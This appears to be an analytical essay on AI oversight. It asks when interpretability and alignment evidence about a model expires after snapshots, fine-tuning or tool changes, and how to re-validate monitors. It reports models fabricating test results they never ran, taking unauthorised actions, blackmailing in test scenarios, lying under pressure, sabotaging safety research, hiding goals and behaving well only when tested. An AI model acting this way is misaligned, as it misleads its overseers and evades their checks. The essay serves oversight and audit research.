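For that analysis, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder and asked it to find places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. The investigator worked through transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot. In some cases the model knowingly made something up, or took an unauthorised action while thinking its environment was fake. After people reviewed the findings, Anthropic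 concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It had no way to run code, but it reported that one of its two new strategies had clearly won in its test runs. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model was aware it had run nothing. It is hard to tell whether the released model would do the same. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. But those tests don't compare it with its early snapshot, so they don't show what later training changed.

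The game example is a finding of presence, and it remains useful as a lead because Anthropic can look for the same thing in the final snapshot. The overall conclusion is less reliable as evidence about the final snapshot, because it is close to a finding of absence and the snapshot it was based on was later trained further.

Anthropic may have used an early snapshot because its autoencoders typically start from a checkpoint taken partway through training, and so may work better on an early snapshot than on the final one. Anthropic doesn't identify this autoencoder's checkpoint in its account of the analysis. A simple check would be to test that the autoencoder works on the final snapshot, then feed the flagged transcripts to that snapshot and compare the descriptions.

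Anthropic also used earlier snapshots to test whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Experts generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model can do. Anthropic calls this version representative of the final model. Readers could easily miss that an earlier version was used, because the summary of these risk evaluations reads as if all of them were run on the final snapshot.

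In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI compares Astra with older models, but the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. OpenAI also warns that its graders, datasets and evaluations change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. Within three weeks of publishing the card, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who cites one of Astra's alignment scores therefore needs to say which version of the evaluation produced it.

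Two older examples show how much the wording can vary. xAI ran all the evaluations in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint" but doesn't explain how that checkpoint differs from the final one. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more specific. AISI tested two released Claude models and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. None sabotaged safety research, though the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused some of the tasks. AISI labeled the snapshot "Opus 4.5 Preview" in the paper, so readers can see that its results aren't about the released version.

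| Model | Finding | Version behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Tests of honesty and factual accuracy | Final snapshot |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Descriptions of activations | Early snapshot |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Expert tests on weapons | Generally an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Older OpenAI models in the GPT-6 Astra card | Scores for comparison | Possibly later than the version tested at launch |
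| Grok 4 Fast | All evaluations | Near-final checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's sabotage tests | Pre-release snapshot |

Testing an unfinished model can be reasonable, because an outside tester who wants to influence the decision to release a model has to start before that decision, when the final version may not exist yet. But a reader can't tell how much the remaining training affected the findings unless the developer describes that training or repeats some of the tests.

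Outsiders often can't fill this gap. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that its public API doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices across the industry. Interpretability findings are even harder to check because an outsider would also need the model's activations.

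### Differences that a checkpoint's name leaves out

Even the exact checkpoint may not identify what people are using. xAI found that Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers in 47% of cases on a test that pressures models to lie. Adding a short instruction to be truthful lowered the rate to 21% without changing the weights. The deployed system prompt didn't include that instruction, so the 47% figure is the one that applies to the product.

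A conversation with Fable 5.1 can also switch to a less capable model partway through, when a safety classifier detects a request in a restricted area. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 taking over after cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 after requests about biology or AI research. The switch made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. Findings about Fable 5.1's activations don't apply to what the other model writes after the switch.

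The tests can change as well. Anthropic updated the software for a virology test that includes images, and the new version reversed the order of two existing models:

| Version of the test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Updated | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they are small enough to be noise. But someone who compared Opus 5's score on the old version with Mythos 5's score on the updated one would conclude that the models were equal.

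Anthropic handled another change of tool better. In a test of whether models can complete a harmful side task without a monitor detecting it, Anthropic replaced the monitor with Claude Opus 4.8 and tested the older models against the new monitor too. Readers can therefore compare the rates for all the models in the card, but they can't compare them with the rates in earlier cards.

### How risk reports use evidence from earlier models

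Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report covering all of its models at that time, and it publishes a system card with each new release. The system card discusses the new model, "including how the model changes (or does not change) the overall risk assessment". A new model therefore requires a comparison with the last risk report, but not a new report. The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models and actions up to 15 July, and the system card for Mythos 5.1 builds on it.

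This approach resembles change-impact analysis, because Anthropic keeps a general argument and examines how each model affects it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) labels the alignment section an update "as a Delta", meaning a difference from the earlier assessment. The approach saves work, but each new conclusion depends on how far evidence from earlier models still applies.

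Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview spells out the main reason for using such evidence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier Claude models lacked the ability to hide a coherent harmful goal reliably across a very large number of uses.
2. If one of them had had such a goal, people would probably have seen warning signs after its release.
3. Nobody saw such signs.
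4. Anthropic's development process therefore tends to produce models without such goals, at least when the models resemble these earlier ones.
5. A new model from the same process is therefore unlikely to have one.

This argument concerns a process rather than a checkpoint, so it can still hold after an update that makes a probe useless. It is weakest at the step from the earlier models to the new one. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than previous releases had been, and Anthropic wrote that "we accord less overall weight to this continuity argument than we have previously". It also allowed that the argument could fail if corrupted training data made a new model differ sharply from the last one, or if a model was cautious enough to do nothing suspicious for months.

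The argument also weakens as models improve, because a more capable model may be able to hide a goal that its predecessors couldn't. Similarly, when Anthropic experimented with training Claude Sonnet 4 models to be misaligned, small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. Because those experiments used Sonnet 4 models, Anthropic is much less confident that the result applies to Mythos Preview.

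AISI's results are a reason to take these limits seriously. AISI found no research sabotage in the Opus 4.5 snapshot. According to Simula, it later found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The two sets of tests may have differed, so the results don't show that the rate of sabotage rose from zero. But anyone who relied on the earlier result to judge the newer model would have been misled.

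Interpretability plays a small part in the argument for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that limited work on the internals of recent models gives it further reassurance about them. That work used its own model snapshots and tools, so an auditor relying on this reassurance would have to trace it back to the earlier system cards.

### Revising an assessment when the weights stay the same

New evidence can also undermine an assessment of an old model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed the model's alignment risk partly by comparing it with Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5's risk as very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. Reports of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations made Anthropic less certain, and in August it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low.

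The conclusion about Opus 5 rested on the one about Fable 5, so an engineer using Kelly and McDermid's method would question both, even if neither model's weights had changed. Opus 5 may still be no riskier than Fable 5, but it can no longer be soundly described as "no riskier than a model with very low risk".

Anthropic sometimes corrects a system card after publishing it. In June 2026, it changed a safeguard on Fable 5 so that certain requests would go to an Opus model. It then deleted a no longer relevant footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard, and recorded the deletion in a change log. This is a sensible way to retire a stale statement because readers who cited the footnote can find out that it no longer applies.

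The report on Mythos Preview also has a section listing observations that could change its risk assessment. An auditor can look for these instead of working out from the argument what would count against it.

### Whether repeated testing weakens the final result

Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then judges a model's risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Repeated testing provides more data than a single test at the end would, but it can also make a good final result less informative.

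A critic of the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 objected that if a developer keeps testing snapshots, uses the results to guide training, and stops when a snapshot passes, the released model is bound to pass. Passing would then be weak evidence that the model is aligned. The model might have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests, or it might recognise tests and behave well until after its release.

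A simple calculation shows how selection alone can cause trouble. Suppose a snapshot with a serious flaw has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. If a developer tests ten such snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so their results wouldn't be independent and the real figure would be lower. Training on the test results could make this worse, because it improves the model's performance on these tests in particular.

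A member of the assessment team replied that the team hadn't worked this way. Most of the assessment used an adaptive search for situations in which the model would misbehave, not a fixed list of questions that training could target. The team also reported some behaviour without trying to train it away. For example, it didn't train specifically against the model's tendency to resort to blackmail in test scenarios, because the team didn't understand the cause and considered a narrow patch unacceptable. The team member added that the assessment wasn't meant to be a safety case, and that the main argument for releasing Opus 4 was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

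The reply answers the charge that the model had merely memorised the tests, but the author acknowledged that the general problem remains. A developer could keep training until even its best adaptive search finds nothing, and the result would again be partly due to selection. The author thought the team hadn't done much of this for Opus 4.

A colleague who also worked on the assessment gave a different reason for testing many snapshots. A deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage of its training, for instance by misbehaving in only the most realistic tests. Findings from early snapshots can therefore reveal a problem that the model later became better at hiding, although they can't establish that the released model is safe.

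The same colleague said that the team had not held any evaluation back until the end. Holding one back would address much of the objection. In the calculation above, a flawed snapshot that had passed by luck would still have only a 10% chance of passing a new, independent test with the same error rate. An interpretability test could be the one held back if the developer kept it out of both training and the choice of snapshot. Once a developer trains against a probe, a reassuring score from that probe is almost worthless.

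### What company policies and laws require

Most leading AI companies have written policies on when to test their models for severe risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them, all except those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI, set out when or how often the company would run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Companies also revise these policies. METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by April 2026 Anthropic was using version 3.

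The policies in METR's comparison mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A company could therefore re-evaluate a model on schedule without repeating its search for a hidden objective. However, Google DeepMind's policy also has thresholds for misalignment, and xAI's covers loss of control.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 also apply to these companies. In September 2026, Anthropic listed both among the rules it follows. Under the code, companies should define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, and may also include its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither of these provisions mentions interpretability evidence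 or a change of evaluation tool.

The code also has provisions on updating a company's report about a model, and SB 53 covers substantially modified models as well as new ones. But the size of a modification is a poor guide to whether interpretability evidence still holds. In Duan's experiments, small adapters often damaged frozen probes, though few people would call such an adapter a substantial modification. Replacing an explainer or a judge doesn't modify the subject model, so a duty that depends only on changes to the model wouldn't cover it.

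### A proposal for audit conclusions that expire

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose making an audit's conclusions depend openly on the conditions behind them. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part tends to change:

| What a claim depends on | Proposed check |
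|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture and security practices | A deep assessment, for example once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, post-training and incidents | A review when the event happens |
| API behaviour, configuration and patterns of use | Continuous automated monitoring |

An interpretability finding would mostly belong in the middle row, because post-training changes the weights.

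They also propose "live certification", in which each certificate would state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway, and what would count as a material change. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Companies would tell auditors about planned changes in advance. For interpretability evidence, the conditions should also include the interpreter's version, since the interpreter can be replaced without the model version changing.

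How well an auditor could enforce this depends on access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. At the lowest level, an audit takes weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor, so its conclusions don't stay reliable for long. At the second, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and verifies that the model being examined is the one the company deploys. This check would catch an early snapshot presented as the released model. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

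The third level adds extensive interpretability research, automated detection of changes in behaviour, and certificates that lose their status automatically after a material change. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level, about $1 million at the second, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

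Frequent releases make even the second level difficult. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* appeared on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the system card for the 5.1 models. An auditor who started a three-month audit of Mythos 5.1 on its release date would have finished after its successor came out. The audit could still help people who kept using the older model, but the auditor would need a way to decide which conclusions to retest on the new one.

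The proposal doesn't settle what should count as a material change. If every new set of weights counted, a certificate for a frequently updated model would be under review much of the time, but if only large gains in capability counted, a minor update could add a hidden objective without triggering a review. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes, and acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold like those in financial auditing.

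## When to re-run or re-validate an automated audit

Under live certification, a certificate loses its full status after a material change, so someone has to decide which changes are material. A developer might also run a new check because a measurement has crossed a threshold, a set date has arrived, or somebody has found a flaw in the method.

### What each trigger catches and misses

An event trigger starts a check whenever the developer changes something, such as the subject model's weights or the interpreter. Its main advantage is that the check can happen before the changed model reaches users. For example, medical device manufacturers in the United States must notify the FDA again if a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). They must also consider unintended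 effects, such as an operating system upgrade interfering with the device's code. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes disagree about what "significant" means.

A developer can avoid that disagreement by checking after every change of weights, however small. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) supports this by proving that testing a model's answers can't guarantee how it will behave after even one more training step on harmless data. The researchers also built language models that passed standard safety tests and became severely misaligned after one such step. They trained these models to fail this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

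Event triggers miss changes that nobody reports and changes that the developer left off the list. A list that covers only weights is too short. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a model's stored memory, its workflows and the rules for its tools can all alter its behaviour while the weights stay the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about inference modes, using Qwen3, whose users can turn its thinking on or off. As Cârlan and colleagues note, the automotive safety standard UL 4600 requires engineers to maintain the safety case after changes in the operating environment as well as in design.

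A measurement trigger starts a check when a number passes a threshold, such as a probe's flag rate or a judge's average score on an anchor set. It can catch unannounced changes, such as a provider's update to a hosted judge, but it misses whatever the number doesn't reflect. Laboratories have the same problem with their instruments. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), by the international accreditation and measurement bodies ILAC and OIML, describes checking an instrument frequently with a simple device and fully calibrating it if it fails. The document warns that the instrument may be failing in a way the device doesn't measure, and that the device itself may change.

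Averages can also hide a local problem. Li simulated a mild drop in quality in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of judging.

A date trigger starts a check after a fixed period. It can catch slow changes that no one thought to measure, but a serious problem may go unnoticed until the next date. Stored weights don't wear out as a thermometer does, so the calendar is a weak reason to re-test an unchanged model with an unchanged interpreter. The better reason is that users, hosted tools and expert knowledge change in the meantime. ILAC and OIML advise against keeping intervals fixed without review. One of their methods lengthens the interval when an instrument is within, for example, 80% of its permitted error, and shortens it when the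 instrument exceeds the limit. (OIML (2022) later put a revised edition to its members for approval.)

The last trigger is new knowledge. Minder and colleagues showed that many of a crosscoder's "new" features were artifacts, which gave auditors a reason to reopen earlier findings that relied on such features, even though no model or tool had changed. This is the only trigger meant to catch evidence that was false from the start. It works only if someone discovers the flaw and the developer has records showing which findings used the flawed method.

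A developer therefore needs all four kinds of trigger. Events such as model updates should start most checks, because the developer controls them and knows about them in advance. Measurements can catch unannounced changes, scheduled checks limit how long an error can last, and new knowledge prompts a review of old findings.

### An action for each change

The table below includes three actions besides re-validating and re-running. "Keep" means citing the old finding unchanged. "Spot-check" means testing a small sample, then testing more if anything looks wrong. "Repair" means realigning, retraining or relabelling the interpreter, then re-validating it. The interpreter has to pass re-validation before any re-run.

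M marks a cell based on measurements of how that kind of evidence responds to that kind of change, and J marks a cell based on judgement.

| Change | Probe | Feature labels | Causal claim | Activation oracle | Finding of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 bits | Spot-check (M) | Spot-check (M) | Spot-check (J) | Spot-check (J) | Spot-check (J) |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Spot-check (M) | Re-validate (M) | Re-run (J) | Re-validate (J) | Re-run (J) |
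| Fine-tuning, with or without LoRA | Re-validate, repair if it fails (M) | Re-validate (M) | Re-run (M) | Re-validate (M) | Re-run (M) |
| Newly trained model | Repair (M) | Repair (M) | Re-run (J) | Repair (J) | Re-run (J) |
| New explainer, judge or agent | Keep (J) | Re-validate (M) | Spot-check (J) | Spot-check (J) | Re-run (J) |
| Retrained feature dictionary | Keep (J) | Repair (M) | Re-run (J) | Keep (J) | Re-run (M) |
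| New prompts, tools or thinking mode | Re-validate (M) | Spot-check (J) | Spot-check (J) | Spot-check (J) | Re-run (M) |

Nineteen of the 35 cells are based on judgement, and the measurements behind the rest come mostly from small open models. The marks for feature labels are also generous, because researchers measured which features were active after quantization and fine-tuning but not whether the old descriptions still fitted them.

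Probes need some check after any weight change. Quantization rarely harmed frozen probes, but Duan still recommends light spot checks because a few did lose accuracy. After fine-tuning, Duan recommends re-validating probes by default and trying realignment first if they need repair. Auditors can use predictions of which probes will fail to order these checks, but not to replace them.

Changing the judge or explainer doesn't affect a probe result unless a judge labelled the probe's training data. If an auditing agent used feature labels, its report needs the same action as those labels.

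Re-running a search after a change of interpreter is the most debatable entry. It is worth doing if the new interpreter has a higher measured detection rate. Otherwise, the developer can keep the old result.

When one release combines several changes, the developer should take the most demanding action in the relevant column. For example, a developer that fine-tunes a model and then quantizes it to 4 bits should do everything in the fine-tuning row and run the tests on the quantized version it will deploy.

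### Why "no significant change" is not a pass

Suppose a probe caught 57 of 60 known attack requests on checkpoint A and 54 of another 60 on checkpoint B. The drop of 5 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 13, so the probe may have become much worse. Testing only 20 requests per checkpoint would make a significant result even less likely, so a developer who treated "not significant" as a pass would have an incentive to collect less data.

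An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first states a tolerance, Δ, the largest change that wouldn't undermine the safety argument. The interpreter passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. With a tolerance of 3 points, the probe in this example fails, because a loss of 13 points is still consistent with the data. If only losses matter, the developer can drop the +Δ limit, which makes this a non-inferiority test.

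Zhang and Yang reported their null results with bounds on the effect size. When they gave the old and new judges identical facts about 128 proposals, the gap between the judges changed by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations, which wasn't significant. Their equivalence test ruled out changes of 0.143 or more. Another experiment, with only 20 paired comparisons, gave an estimate of 0.062 but could rule out only effects of 0.262 or more. The experiments measured different things, but they show why a null result needs a bound.

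The tolerance should come from the safety argument. If the argument depends on a probe catching at least 90% of attacks and the probe originally caught 95%, the tolerance can't exceed 5 percentage points. The tolerance should also apply to the measure the monitor uses. In Duan's tests, the high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 points. A typical probe of this kind would have passed a tolerance of 0.02 on AUC despite that loss.

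### How many known cases a check needs

Even a perfect score on a small sample leaves room for a substantial miss rate. If an interpreter misses a share m of positive cases, the chance that it catches all of 60 independent ones is (1 − m)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

So no misses in 60 known positives shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 5%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. One miss in 60 raises the bound to about 7.7%. Stricter claims need far more cases:

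| Miss rate to rule out | Known positives needed, with no misses | Known positives needed, with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Comparing two checkpoints takes more data than bounding the miss rate on one. Suppose a probe catches 95% of positives on both checkpoints and the developer wants to rule out a drop of 3 percentage points. If the developer uses different positives for each checkpoint, they need about 650 per checkpoint for an 80% chance of ruling out the drop. Running the same positives through both checkpoints reduces the number needed, because the probe will miss many of the same ones. If the two results differ on only 4% of the positives, about 275 are enough.

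These figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble those the interpreter will be used on. Sixty rewordings of one request provide little more evidence than a single request. For hidden objectives, 60 cases are hard to get because each positive case requires a separate model. An auditing agent that succeeded on all 56 of the models from Sheshadri and colleagues would have an upper bound of 5.2% on its failure rate, and that bound would apply only to objectives that resemble the planted ones.

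The false-alarm rate needs its own bound, which the table also gives when known negatives replace known positives. These harmless examples are usually easier to collect, so a developer has little excuse for omitting the bound.

### Small losses that add up

A tolerance limits the loss from one update but not from a series of them. Suppose a probe starts with a recall of 95%, meaning it catches 95% of positives, and each of ten updates lowers recall by 2 points. Assume for simplicity that the developer allows a loss of 3 points and measures recall without error.

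| After update | Recall | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 91% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 85% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 75% | 2 points | 20 points |

The second update fails if the developer compares it with the original validation, but all ten updates pass if each version is compared with the one before, even though the probe ends up missing a quarter of the positives.

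Researchers who test new drugs call this problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. The simulation allowed a loss of 5 points in either the share of sick patients the software identified or the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each proposed update lowered one share by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell, so any two successive updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

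When Feng and colleagues compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell well below their starting values. Policies that compared each update with every previously approved version limited both this decline and the number of mistaken approvals over time. Limiting mistaken approvals matters because each repeated test is another chance for a bad update to pass.

Comparing new versions only with the original also has a weakness, because a version can lose most of the gains made since then and still beat a mediocre starting point. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Of the policies that Feng and colleagues highlight, comparing only with the initial version performed worst in that simulation for this reason. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance.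 A developer should therefore treat the original validation as a fixed minimum and also compare each version with the best one since.

US medical device rules contain a similar safeguard. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the FDA told manufacturers in draft guidance to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared one and to consider the cumulative effect of changes. A manufacturer that had made five small changes without a new clearance would have to consider all five together.

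For interpreters, a fixed floor means keeping the original labelled cases and results. It also affects how a developer repairs a probe. If the developer realigns it by mapping each checkpoint's activations to the previous checkpoint's, errors can build up along the chain of maps. Mapping every checkpoint directly to the original activations avoids this, although the fit may get worse as later checkpoints diverge from the original.

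The original cases can become unsuitable, for instance if users start to phrase attacks differently. Before replacing them, the developer should run the current interpreter on both the old and new cases so that the two baselines can be compared. The developer should also keep some cases out of routine use, because choosing ten successive repairs by their scores on one set of cases may fit the interpreter to those cases.

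### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the evidence is stale, L is the loss from relying on stale evidence, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose that relying on a broken privacy monitor would cost a company $20,000 and that a full re-validation costs $3,000. If fine-tuning gives a 40% chance that the monitor is stale, the expected loss is $8,000 and the company should re-validate. If quantization gives a 2% chance, the expected loss is $400, so a full re-validation isn't worthwhile but a $100 spot check is. The dollar amounts are invented, but the probabilities are of the same order as the failure rates for frozen probes.

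The rule assumes a check always finds the problem. If it finds only a share d of problems, the benefit falls to p × d × L. For a large test with an outdated interpreter, d is close to zero, so the test isn't worth running even if it takes few resources.

The rule is much less helpful for rare and severe harms. Suppose that relying on a false claim that a model has no hidden objective could lead to $10 billion in damage, and that a new audit costs $50,000. The audit is then worthwhile if the probability of such a loss is above 1 in 200,000. To show that the probability is below this level, a developer would need a record of about 600,000 comparable updates without a failure, by the same calculation as for miss rates, and no developer has such a record. One expert might estimate the probability at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10 million. Under the rule, the first would run the audit and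 the second would not.

The loss is just as hard to estimate, and much of it may fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will check too rarely. The cost rule therefore works best for deciding how often to check ordinary monitors, where past failures give a usable estimate of p. For claims about severe harm, the developer should commit in advance to running a new search after any training update, whatever the estimated probability.

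### Whether to re-run everything at every release

Since the tools are automated, a developer could skip these decisions and repeat every test for every release. The computing cost is often small. At the prices Li reports, one call to a strong judge costs about $0.0016, so Zhang and Yang's 200-call test of a new judge would cost about 30 cents. Repeating every test also removes the temptation to call an inconvenient change immaterial, produces a complete series of results, and may catch an effect that nobody would have predicted from the type of update.

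But automation reduces the work in only part of an audit. Someone still has to supply the known answers, and for a deception probe these have to come from the new checkpoint. If an expert takes ten minutes to label each of 300 answers, one re-validation takes 50 hours. Some questions also require repeated training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a robust estimate of a fine-tuned model's safety requires several rounds of fine-tuning, answering and evaluation, and that developers have to balance this rigour against the computation required and the environmental impact.

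More tests also produce more false alarms. If a developer runs 50 independent tests at each release and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, 92% of releases with nothing wrong will still trigger at least one alarm. Staff may then learn to dismiss alarms, as train drivers did when they cancelled a warning buzzer without thinking. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per test keeps the overall rate below 5%, but each test then needs more data to detect a real change.

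The most serious objection to re-running an audit at every release is that the interpreter may itself be out of date. If fine-tuning has pushed most of a probe's scores below its threshold, each new run will produce a low flag rate with a recent date. Readers may trust these results more than an old audit, although they contain almost no information.

A sensible compromise is to run the automated tests at every release but treat their results as leads to investigate until the interpreter has passed re-validation on that version. The developer can then reserve expert labelling for the cases that require it according to the table. Between releases, the developer can monitor the model continuously without having a strong judge score every item. Li's monitor cost about 64% as much as full scoring by the strong judge, or 21% in a version less sensitive to changes.

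This compromise still requires fast re-validation. If a company releases models every two weeks and labelling takes three weeks, it will always be citing unvalidated results. It then has to slow down its releases, limit what it claims, or validate against known answers that don't require new labels, such as measured feature activity.

### What to rely on while a check is pending

When only the subject model has changed, the safest choice is to keep checkpoint A in service until the checks on checkpoint B are complete, because the existing evidence is about A and so isn't stale. When only the interpreter has changed, the developer can keep using the old one if it is still available and nobody has found a flaw in it.

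If the developer has an urgent reason to deploy B, such as a security fix, it can justifiably rely on the old evidence to some extent in the meantime. Where the table calls for a spot-check, the developer can use that evidence for a few days in low-stakes settings. It can rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on the changed part. Duan notes that filters that read only text are easier to reuse across models than activation monitors, though they have no access to the model's internal state. The developer can also restrict B, for instance by requiring a person to review all of its code.

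Old findings that something is present are still useful as leads during this period, but after a training update the developer shouldn't rely, even temporarily, on an old finding that something is absent. Brundage and colleagues propose flagging or downgrading a certificate pending review, which fits this case if the notice names the claims that no longer have support.

Discovering a flaw in an audit method can require a stricter response, because going back to the previous model may not help. If a probe never worked, its results are worthless for both the previous model and the updated one. The developer then has to rely on evidence that didn't use the probe, or restrict both models.

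Interim reliance also needs an end date, or it can become permanent. Brundage and colleagues suggest time limits as one way to keep conclusions from being used after their assumptions stop holding, and the same approach works here. The developer could state that B may run under human review for two weeks, and that it will withdraw B if the re-validation is not complete by then.
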